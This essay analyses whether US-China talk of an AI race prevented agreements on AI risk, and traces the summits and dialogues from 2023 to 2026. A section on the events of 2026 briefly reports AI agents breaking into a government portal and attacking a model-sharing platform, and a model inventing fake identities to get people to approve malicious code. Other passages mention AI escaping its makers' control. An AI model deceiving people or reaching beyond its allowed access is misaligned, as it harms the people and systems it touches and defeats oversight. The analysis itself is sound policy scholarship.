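# Would the United States and China Have Reached AI Risk Agreements Without Threat Narratives?

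## What exactly is being claimed?

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists in both countries warn of dangers that borders would not stop, such as AI that helps someone design a pathogen or escapes its makers' control. Rivals have made agreements about a common danger before, as Washington and Moscow did about nuclear weapons. The United States and China have few such agreements on AI. In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saw "little sign" of an arms control agreement between the two countries.

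Critics of American AI policy say that American politicians and company heads, by describing AI as a national-security race with China, closed off agreements on AI risk that the two governments would otherwise have made. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different, and people usually word it loosely enough to cover several different claims. A "threat narrative" can mean talk of a threat from China or talk of a threat from AI. An "agreement" can mean a yearly meeting or a treaty with inspections, and "closed off" can mean anything from ruling out a deal to delaying it by a year.

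### Securitization

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out its parts. Someone with authority, usually a minister or a government, declares that something with a claim to survive (a state, an economy, a species) faces an existential threat. If the audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, accepts this, the speaker can take measures that the normal rules would not permit. Until the audience accepts it, the declaration is only a "securitizing move".

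The definition of securitization does not depend on whether the threat is real. Traffic kills more people each year than terrorism does, yet governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. Calling AI "securitized" therefore does not imply that anyone has exaggerated the threat.

Vice President JD Vance's speech at the 2025 AI summit in Paris is an American example. He warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the warning as a clear statement of the security-centred view. The speaker is the vice president, the threatened thing is the security of the United States and its allies, and the audience is the governments in the hall and the voters at home. The extraordinary measures are harder to find. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built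 the first atomic bombs, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, but this was only a recommendation. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but it has also repeatedly loosened those restrictions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. On the strict definition, the United States appears to have only partly securitized Chinese AI.

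The Chinese example is a resolution that the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted in 2024. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) gives one of the resolution's aims as "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The same aim appears in The Wire China as an "AI security oversight system". Both translations are fair, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a compilation of public statements, includes Chinese experts who worry that AI could help users "incite the subversion of state power", which is a threat to the domestic political order and doesn't involve a foreign rival.

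Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured this difference by mapping which terms occur close together in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, the term most strongly tied to *anquan* was "stability", while in the American texts "robustness" and "reliability" were most strongly tied to "safety". They infer that governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things, and that international coordination fails partly for that reason. If they are right, some agreements are missing because the two sides never meant the same thing by "AI safety", rather than because of race talk or simply because of rivalry. This inference goes well beyond the data, though, because word patterns in regulations show how drafters write, and the study doesn't examine any negotiations. None of the five best-connected terms in the American texts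 names a rival, which suggests that race talk may appear more in speeches and strategy papers than in rules.

### Rival threat and shared danger

Vance's warning is an example of rival-threat framing, which describes AI as dangerous mainly because the other country may gain or use it first. Shared-danger framing describes AI as dangerous to both countries, whoever builds it. One politician can use both. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In January 2025 he also spoke of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) interprets as a worry about losing control of it.

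Both framings can count as securitization, so the term alone is not enough to draw conclusions about agreements. The political scientist Nathan Sears's dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, contrasts national securitization with "macrosecuritization", in which the thing to protect is humanity as a whole. Sears compared the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1942–1946, the creation of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968–1972, and AI since 2014. He concluded that great powers fail to unite against a common threat when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the threat itself. He named three conditions that determine which fear is stronger: the stability of the distribution of power, the strength of the domestic groups promoting each narrative, and leaders' beliefs. The first condition complicates the claim that threat narratives prevent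 agreements, because a shifting balance of power could be a confounder that makes leaders both talk about rivals and refuse to sign agreements.

*Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter by Wæver, had already described both effects. It calls East–West détente "negotiated desecuritization", in which Western governments worked to get Eastern ones to treat contacts as ordinary politics rather than as threats to the regime. Critics of race talk have this pattern in mind. But the chapter also describes German unification, when a shared sense of danger helped. Each major power feared that the process might become explosive, and this mutual fear led each to restrain itself and take the others' concerns into account.

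The same argument can also combine both framings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* found many readers in Washington, granted that superintelligent AI might escape control. He argued that the United States should therefore get well ahead, since a lead could buy time for safety work. *Against Aschenbrenner* uses Sears's distinction to classify the essay as national securitization. Counting how often officials mention catastrophe would not show which framing they are using, because the same catastrophe can be used to argue for talks or for faster development.

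### Four levels of agreement

The agreements that the two governments might have made differ a great deal in what they demand.

1. Regular contact: officials meet about AI on a schedule and owe each other little beyond attendance.
2. Incident notification: each government tells the other when an AI system fails or causes an accident, especially one that could look like an attack.
3. Joint declarations of principle: both sign a text about how states or developers should behave, with no means of checking.
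4. Verified limits on development or deployment: both accept a ceiling or a ban, together with verification, the means by which one party checks that the other keeps an agreement.

Levels 1 to 3 cover most of what moderate voices in China ask for. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic. Xiao proposes instead that the two sides exchange information about failures and accidents, keep channels open for crises, and agree on baseline principles for high-risk uses.

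Level 4 raises the technical problem of verification, which the other levels mostly avoid. Brundage and Werner suggest that each side could check the other's commitments by tracking the use of computing power, and they point to the Joint Verification Experiment, a Cold War trial of methods for checking nuclear treaties. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring. They also expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which tracking large computing centres would not detect. Joint research into verification methods is a possible intermediate step. Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, find that such research may be suitable for rivals.

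The levels are ordered only roughly by difficulty. A declaration can be easier to agree to than a notification, since a government that reports an accident also reveals a weakness. Still, how much politer language could have helped depends on the level. It would not have produced a verified limit where no one knows how to verify one. A regular meeting faces almost no technical obstacles, so the political mood could well determine whether it happens.

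### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that framing the other country as a threat made agreement impossible. A single agreement signed while that framing was in full use refutes the claim for agreements of that kind. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, a year after Washington imposed sweeping chip controls, so the claim is already false for declarations of principle, at least multilateral ones. Someone could still limit the claim to bilateral agreements or to verified limits, but would have to make that restriction explicit.

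A more careful version of the claim is that the threat framing made agreement less likely. One signed agreement does not refute this, just as one healthy smoker does not refute the link between smoking and cancer. It would count against the claim if, other things being similar, the two governments agreed about as often in periods or on subjects with heavy rival-threat talk as they did without it. Records of a failed negotiation could also count against it if they showed that the parties were stuck on an issue that different language would not have resolved, such as inspection.

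Another version of the claim is that threat narratives delayed or weakened agreements without preventing them. Testing this requires comparing the date and text of the signed agreement with those of the first proposal. If officials signed soon after that proposal, and the signed text was as strong, the narratives did little to delay or weaken the agreement. Almost any agreement could have come earlier or been stronger, so people who make this claim say very little unless they specify the better agreement they have in mind.

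None of the three specifies whether the imagined world lacks only the threat narratives or also the policies that accompanied them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the aggressive American approach to China for upending progress towards a global AI safety framework, and that approach includes policies, above all chip controls, as well as words. Suppose Beijing stayed out of talks because of the chip controls and would have ignored the speeches. Then race talk is to blame only if the controls would not have happened without it. Treating the words and the measures as a package is natural in the theory of Buzan and his co-authors, where the words serve to justify the measures. But the package will have a larger effect than the words alone, and evidence about one effect is not evidence about the other.

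### Who believes what

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke make the case against the race narrative in The Wire China. They write that the "winner-takes-all nature" of the story "hamstrings prospects for global cooperation on AI". This claims only that the narrative makes cooperation less likely, and they add that there are other obstacles. Xiao proposes a mechanism in *Beyond the AI Race*, arguing that once people see AI as a race, a politician who proposes cooperation appears to be conceding advantage, and each side reads even the other's precautions as hostile moves. Xiao also thinks that Chinese diplomacy treats trust as a precondition for cooperation, while Western governments expect rules to build it. If so, hostile language should do more damage with Beijing than with a partner who will sign first and trust later, but any other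 source of distrust would do the same damage.

Direct evidence for the effect is scarce. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu recounts a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as Washington released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, which describes a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, relayed to Liu by an American who was there, and it concerns debate inside China. Neither Liu nor Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke identify an agreement that was under discussion and failed for an identifiable reason. Their accounts are also not independent, because Liu's article draws on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

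Realist scholars of international relations, whose work Guo and Zhang summarise, treat AI as a strategic asset whose governance follows from competition for economic and military advantage. On that view, rivalry would have blocked serious agreement whatever language people used about AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the clearest model of this view in order to argue against it. Each country chooses whether to race for AGI or hold back, and the numbers show how the results rank for one of them.

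| What happens | Value to a country, on the pro-racing view | Value after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The pro-racing view treats AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing gives a country a payoff of 4 instead of 3; if the rival races, racing gives it 2 instead of 0. Racing is better either way, so both countries race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back. On this view, describing the situation differently would not change the payoffs. Only verification and penalties could change the outcome, by making it harder to cheat or by punishing a country that is caught.

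The second set of numbers reflects Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that the prize is smaller and the race more dangerous. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true, but the slightest doubt about the rival still favours racing. If the rival races with probability *p*, racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*, and holding back is worth 3 − 3*p*. If a country instead values racing alone at only 2, because the winner too might lose control of what it built, racing is worth 2 − *p*, and holding back is better whenever *p* is below one half. In that game, the better choice depends on what each side expects of the other, and talk can change those expectations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point without the arithmetic when they argue that a country that races may persuade its opponent to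 race, so that the race becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. They belong only in part with the critics of race talk, because they mainly oppose racing itself.

The realist argument depends on how leaders rank the possible outcomes, and that ranking is a matter of belief. Leaders who accept the rival-threat framing see holding back alone as the disaster to avoid, while those who accept the shared-danger framing think that winning may be a disaster too. The realist can answer that leaders discount talk and judge a rival by its capabilities, and that some reasons for refusing to cooperate have nothing to do with framing. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, note that joint safety research can itself advance dangerous capabilities or leak sensitive information.

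In Brundage and Werner's account, fear of AI's dangers is part of what brings the United States and China together. Both countries want humanity to survive, they argue, and rivals can act on that without liking each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines while competing for nuclear dominance. Brundage and Werner even think Trump's taste for deals might make an agreement easier, since a deal needs shared interests but not shared values. They also accept that language matters, and warn that Beijing may take extreme steps if American AI looks like a threat to the Party's rule.

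Others distrust fear of any kind as a basis for policy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that managing risks, rather than identifying threats, leads to more cooperative responses in the long run. Wæver had a related worry about the environment. He thought the language of security belonged to conflicts between parties with intentions, and pollution has none. An AI accident has none either, but officials who discuss one in the language of security may soon look for a country behind it, roughly as Aschenbrenner did in his argument.

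Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke object to the story about China, so a world without the "threat narratives" they criticize would still have every warning about AI itself. If Brundage and Werner are right, a world in which nobody called AI dangerous at all might well have fewer agreements than the real one, because governments would have had less reason to want them.

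## What have the two governments agreed on AI risk so far?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders reached some understanding about AI at five summits, and officials held two rounds of talks on its risks. The results fall within the first three of the four levels of agreement, and neither country has accepted a limit on the AI it may build.

| Date | Place | What the two sides agreed | Level |
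|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside | To hold government talks on AI risk | 1 |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Nothing beyond the meeting itself | 1 |
| November 2024 | Lima | That humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | 3 |
| May 2026 | Beijing | To hold a dialogue between governments | 1 |
| September 2026 | Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | 1 and 2 |
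| November 2026 | Shenzhen | By the American account, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | 3 |

Both governments also signed the multilateral Bletchley Declaration, and in 2024 each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the United Nations General Assembly.

### From Woodside to Lima

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, they agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. They did not announce a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported a few days before the meeting that they would.

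This is the closest thing in the record to a near miss, meaning an agreement that was under discussion and failed for an identifiable reason, but the record doesn't show why it failed. The newspaper's sources may have known of an agreed draft, or only that one side wanted one. Both governments had possible military motives for refusing. That August the Pentagon had announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to counter the size of China's forces, and a ban on autonomous weapons would have interfered with it. China was enlarging its nuclear arsenal and had little wish to discuss it. Either motive could have prevented the pledge even if nobody had given speeches about a race.

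The talks promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and lasted a day. American officials had said beforehand that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. At the meeting the Chinese delegation objected to those restrictions, the American delegation complained about China's misuse of AI, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In August Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Beijing. According to the Chinese account of their talks, the two governments would hold a second round on AI "at an appropriate time", but none took place while Biden was in office.

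The second round of AI talks is a better candidate for a near miss, because both governments had at least discussed holding it. But it may have failed for several reasons other than rhetoric about an AI race. Biden had left the presidential race in July, so Beijing had reason to wait and see who would succeed him. China also had a long-standing objection to American chip controls. That same July, it suspended separate talks with Washington on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan, which shows that it was willing to withhold talks about risk because of a dispute unrelated to AI. Blaming the race rhetoric would require evidence that it mattered in addition to these other factors.

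Biden and Xi reached one more agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement is a declaration of principle and would be hard to verify because an inspector would have to see the software inside a nuclear command system. Still, the two leaders reached it despite the sensitive subject and poor timing. China had suspended the arms control talks four months earlier, and in September it had declined to endorse a text on military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported at a conference in Seoul.

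If the report before the Woodside summit was accurate, the two governments agreed to the nuclear part of the planned pledge a year late and have not agreed to the part about autonomous weapons.

The Biden administration spoke in terms of competition rather than partnership in these years. Sullivan said in 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks before the Lima meeting, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI whose first aim was for the United States to lead the world in developing it.

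### The gap of 2025 and the Beijing summit

The two governments held no official talks on AI risk for more than a year after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That February, China signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, but the United States did not. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October, the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate.

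Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the gap. Before the visit, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cited a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Four days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the talks would be the first of their kind under the Trump administration.

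This was a promise of regular contact, the same thing Biden and Xi had promised at Woodside two and a half years earlier.

### The September channel

The talks opened in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, four days before Xi met Trump at the White House. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He described the arrangement as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were outside the talks, though Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen that issue.

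Accounts of that first day differ. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. The Chinese account listed AI among the subjects but, as Stanciuc noted, did not address the American proposal.

The doubt lasted less than a week, until the White House published the results of Xi's visit on 25 September. The Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely except in the following points.

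| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The American text says "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and uses the new term for all AI. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, so someone who reads only that text could think that the two countries had agreed to discuss a future technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) keep the old one. The difference is probably cosmetic, but it could matter if an official ever had to decide whether an ordinary malfunction was an "SI incident".

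Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which AI incidents would justify using the channel between the two governments or what each side would have to tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps, and no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

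The September agreement reaches the second level, incident notification, only in principle. The two governments have agreed to have a channel but have not yet written the terms that would oblige them to use it. For example, if an American company's AI agents broke into a computer system in a third country, as OpenAI's did in Australia that June, the published terms don't make clear whether Washington would have to notify Beijing.

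American officials stressed how little they had conceded. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). At the time of the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He had made his remark about winning AI to reporters earlier that month (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

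Xi used softer language, telling Trump that the two countries compete but have more room to cooperate, and that they should not guard against each other, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026).

### Shenzhen, and what comes next

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. In a speech in New York nine days earlier, Bessent said that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported.

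Then, on the Monday of the summit week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Chinese commentators had already complained of a double standard. China Daily's editorial of 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), said that Washington's restrictions on high-tech exports to China contradicted its calls for cooperation on AI, but still supported the talks.

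The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the Lima statement, whose firm commitment covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how far beyond, because Bessent gave two versions of the agreement in the same interview. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own targets in an operation ordered by a general would violate the first version but might satisfy the second. If the second version is accurate, the agreement does not replace the pledge on autonomous weapons that the South China Morning Post had reported in 2023.

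So far, the only evidence for the principle is Bessent's statement. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two accounts don't contradict each other, since Xi's general phrase may cover human involvement in military decisions and a principle is not quite a mechanism. But they differ much more than the two accounts of Lima did. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement from the meeting, but the phrase in its title has no clear origin in either government's account, and it deserves little weight.

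There is also no clear public evidence that the dialogue session due in November took place. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, but two days before the leaders' meeting EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date. The presidents discussed AI, but the promised session was meant to be a separate meeting of officials, with experts and an agenda. If the session did not happen, the governments missed the first deadline in the September agreement, much as they did with the second round of the Geneva talks, which would be a bad sign for even regular contact.

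The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. The unfinished business for that meeting is mostly trade, namely tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reported, so any progress on AI there will probably come from the two presidents' own meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which covers the whole relationship.

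### What moved the two sides in 2026

The usual explanation for the September agreement is that AI had frightened people over the summer. In June an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics portal. In July other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented fake identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. ChinaTechNews.com links the agreement to these fears, and Bessent's remarks support the link. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, he told CNBC that he wanted the two countries to reach a common understanding of the main risks, and he gave runaway agents as his first example.

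Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, before any of the incidents happened, so something else led to that agreement. The incidents may explain the incident channel, which does not appear in any report of the May summit.

A thaw in trade relations is the obvious candidate to explain the AI talks. China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan session as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the words of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Both sides sent their tariff negotiators. By then the two governments had a truce to extend and needed results for several summits, and an AI dialogue was an easy one to offer. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) lists the channel beside faster work on military crisis communications, and describes a summit without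 major breakthroughs. If better trade relations made the AI talks possible, a trade dispute could end them, and critics of race talk would then have to separate the effect of such talk from the effect of tariffs.

Chinese state media and commentators had another theory, Asia Times (2026) reported in July. They thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. The theory flatters Beijing and comes with no evidence from inside the American government, but the reasoning is sensible. A government that worries about what its rival is building has a reason to ask for more information, and Bessent did say he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a government to request talks as well as to refuse them.

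Elsewhere, framing the other country as a threat hindered cooperation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that slowing the most advanced AI would require the United States and China to cooperate, but he also warned that China must not come to dominate the technology. Trump dismissed fears that AI threatened human existence as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. The Chinese leadership and state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Each government treated a warning about a danger to both countries as the other country's trick. ChinaTechNews.com, which reports both reactions, adds that the rhetoric had cooled by the time of the summit.

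This episode is better evidence for the critics than a general complaint about hostile speeches, because it shows step by step how a shared danger can come to be seen as a threat from a rival. It also shows that this shift can quickly stop mattering, since the same two governments agreed on an incident channel within weeks. The cooler language may have made the agreement possible, or the leaders may have already decided to agree and told people to soften their language. The order of events fits both explanations.

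Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the summit saw competition as the main obstacle to doing more. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action hard. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even those.

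### Which versions of the claim survive

US and Chinese officials have met to discuss AI risk under both Biden and Trump, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed in principle to notify each other of incidents. The claim that framing the other country as a threat made agreement impossible is therefore false for the first three levels. It is still false if limited to bilateral agreements, because the Lima statement was bilateral.

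They did all this while officials still framed AI as a race. In 2026 Trump spoke of winning AI in the same month he agreed to the channel. The new chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne reported that Bessent announced the principle on military decisions in an interview. In the same interview, he said that American companies had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

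The channel has no published threshold, the principle on military decisions has no published text, and the dialogue may have missed its first date. A defender might argue, with some reason, that these agreements are too weak to count. But weak agreements are what the "later or weaker" version predicts, so anyone who argues this has given up "impossible" for that version.

Race talk may also have made agreements less likely, though the record offers little evidence that it did. The two governments reached no new bilateral agreement on AI in the eighteen months between Lima and the Beijing summit, then reached several in the following six months. Race talk was heavy in both periods, and Trump talked about winning throughout. If his language stayed roughly the same while the number of agreements changed, something else must explain most of the change, most likely trade and the summer's incidents.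 Still, the talks might have resumed in 2025 with less race talk, and a comparison of two short periods under one president can't rule that out.

Chip controls allow a slightly better comparison. The American side kept them out of the talks in both 2024 and 2026. The Chinese side protested in 2024, and no second round followed, but in 2026 it agreed to a channel within five days. Excluding chips therefore cannot by itself have prevented agreement, although it may have increased the concessions needed to reach one or removed something Washington could have traded. In November, Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, still counted the chip restrictions among the big unresolved disputes.

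"Later or weaker" fits the record best because there were delays. The next round of talks after Geneva came about 28 months later. The declaration on nuclear weapons came a year after the first reports of such a pledge. The principle on other military decisions came three years after those reports, in a form that may not cover autonomous weapons. The incident channel is the exception, since the two governments agreed to it five days after the United States proposed it. But the United States could have proposed it sooner, because governments knew about AI accidents well before the summer of 2026.

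Most of these delays have several possible causes. For weakness, there is at least one piece of direct testimony. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is the rival-threat argument, given by the person who made the decision. This evidence is weaker because Trump also opposes global AI rules in general, on the ground that they could stifle AI. He might have refused the same guardrails for a different stated reason even if China had no AI industry.

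The record contains almost nothing on verified limits, the fourth level. None of the reported talks included a proposal for a ceiling on development or for inspections, so there is no failed negotiation to examine. Such a proposal may not have been made because of race talk, because there was no trusted method of verification, or because neither government wanted a limit.

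## How can a claim about what would have happened be tested?

Several things could explain why the two governments held no second round of AI talks in 2024, and nobody can rerun that year without the rhetoric about an AI race to see whether it mattered. Political scientists have the same difficulty with the causes of wars and revolutions, and several have tried to define what separates a serious argument about an alternative history from a guess.

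### Imagining a case or comparing cases

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that analysts who cannot run experiments have only two ways to check whether one event caused another. They can imagine the case without the supposed cause and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred, or they can compare other real cases with and without that cause to see whether the outcome tends to accompany it.

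A single case contains too little information to choose between explanations. Fearon describes the problem using degrees of freedom, meaning the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. There is one case and at least four explanations for why talks didn't happen in 2024 (talk of an AI race, chip controls, Taiwan and the American election), which gives 1 − 4 − 1 = −4, and the facts alone fit any of the four. Adding three comparable cases raises the figure only to −1. Researchers with few cases therefore tend to both compare cases where they can and argue about what would have happened within each one.

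Comparing actual cases also requires an assumption about what would have happened. Suppose governments sign more agreements in years when their leaders speak mildly about each other. Anyone who credits the mild language has to assume that if the leaders had spoken harshly in those same years, the other influences on agreements would have been much the same. Fearon writes this assumption as E(X′e) = 0, which means that the causes under study (X) do not vary systematically with the other causes (e). If good trade relations both soften the speeches and produce the agreements, the assumption is false. Trade is then a confounder, and anyone relying on the comparison will attribute its effect to the speeches. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the cause at random, which researchers cannot do with presidents' speeches.

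Analysts who imagine what would have happened have no frequencies to count, so they have to rely on general principles about how people behave and on facts about the case. Sometimes these are enough. Fearon remarks that nobody needs a survey to conclude that a gunshot through the heart caused a death. Weighing several causes takes more work. To show that race talk mattered more than chip controls, an analyst would have to describe one world with race talk but no controls and another with controls but no race talk, then argue that failure was more likely in the first.

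Fearon also warns against calling every necessary event a cause. Pascal suggested that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her and Western history might have gone differently. But her nose did not cause the First World War, because it made that war no more likely than countless other outcomes. Similarly, critics who blame talk of an AI race for a failed meeting have to show that it made failure markedly more likely, not just that it was somewhere in the chain of events beforehand.

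### Cotenability

An imagined change is cotenable if it is compatible with everything else the argument holds fixed. Fearon takes the term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Fearon's main example is the "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders before 1914 that striking first brought enormous advantages. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that this belief was a major cause of the First World War. Without it, he argued, each state would have felt less pressure to mobilise first in the summer of 1914, armies might have gone to their own trenches instead of crossing frontiers, and Britain would have had more time to warn Germany. He thought the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have stayed small.

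Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that the great powers had offensive plans partly to protect their allies. They could not have made credible threats on an ally's behalf with purely defensive armies, so Germany might have lost Austria-Hungary to Russia, or Russia might have lost France to Germany. If Sagan is right, Van Evera cannot remove the belief and leave the rest of 1914 as it was, because without it the powers would have faced a different strategic problem that could also have led to war.

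This dispute closely resembles the one about AI. Van Evera, like the critics of race talk, blamed a widespread belief in the advantage of moving first. Anyone answering those critics as Sagan answered Van Evera would have to say what else would change if leaders stopped believing in the race, and why that change would also prevent agreement.

Fearon's other example is Robert Fogel's estimate that without railways the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century, partly because people would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that any theory of invention strong enough to predict the earlier engine would probably also predict the railways. He concluded that a counterfactual is illegitimate if a good theory implies that its premise could not have been true.

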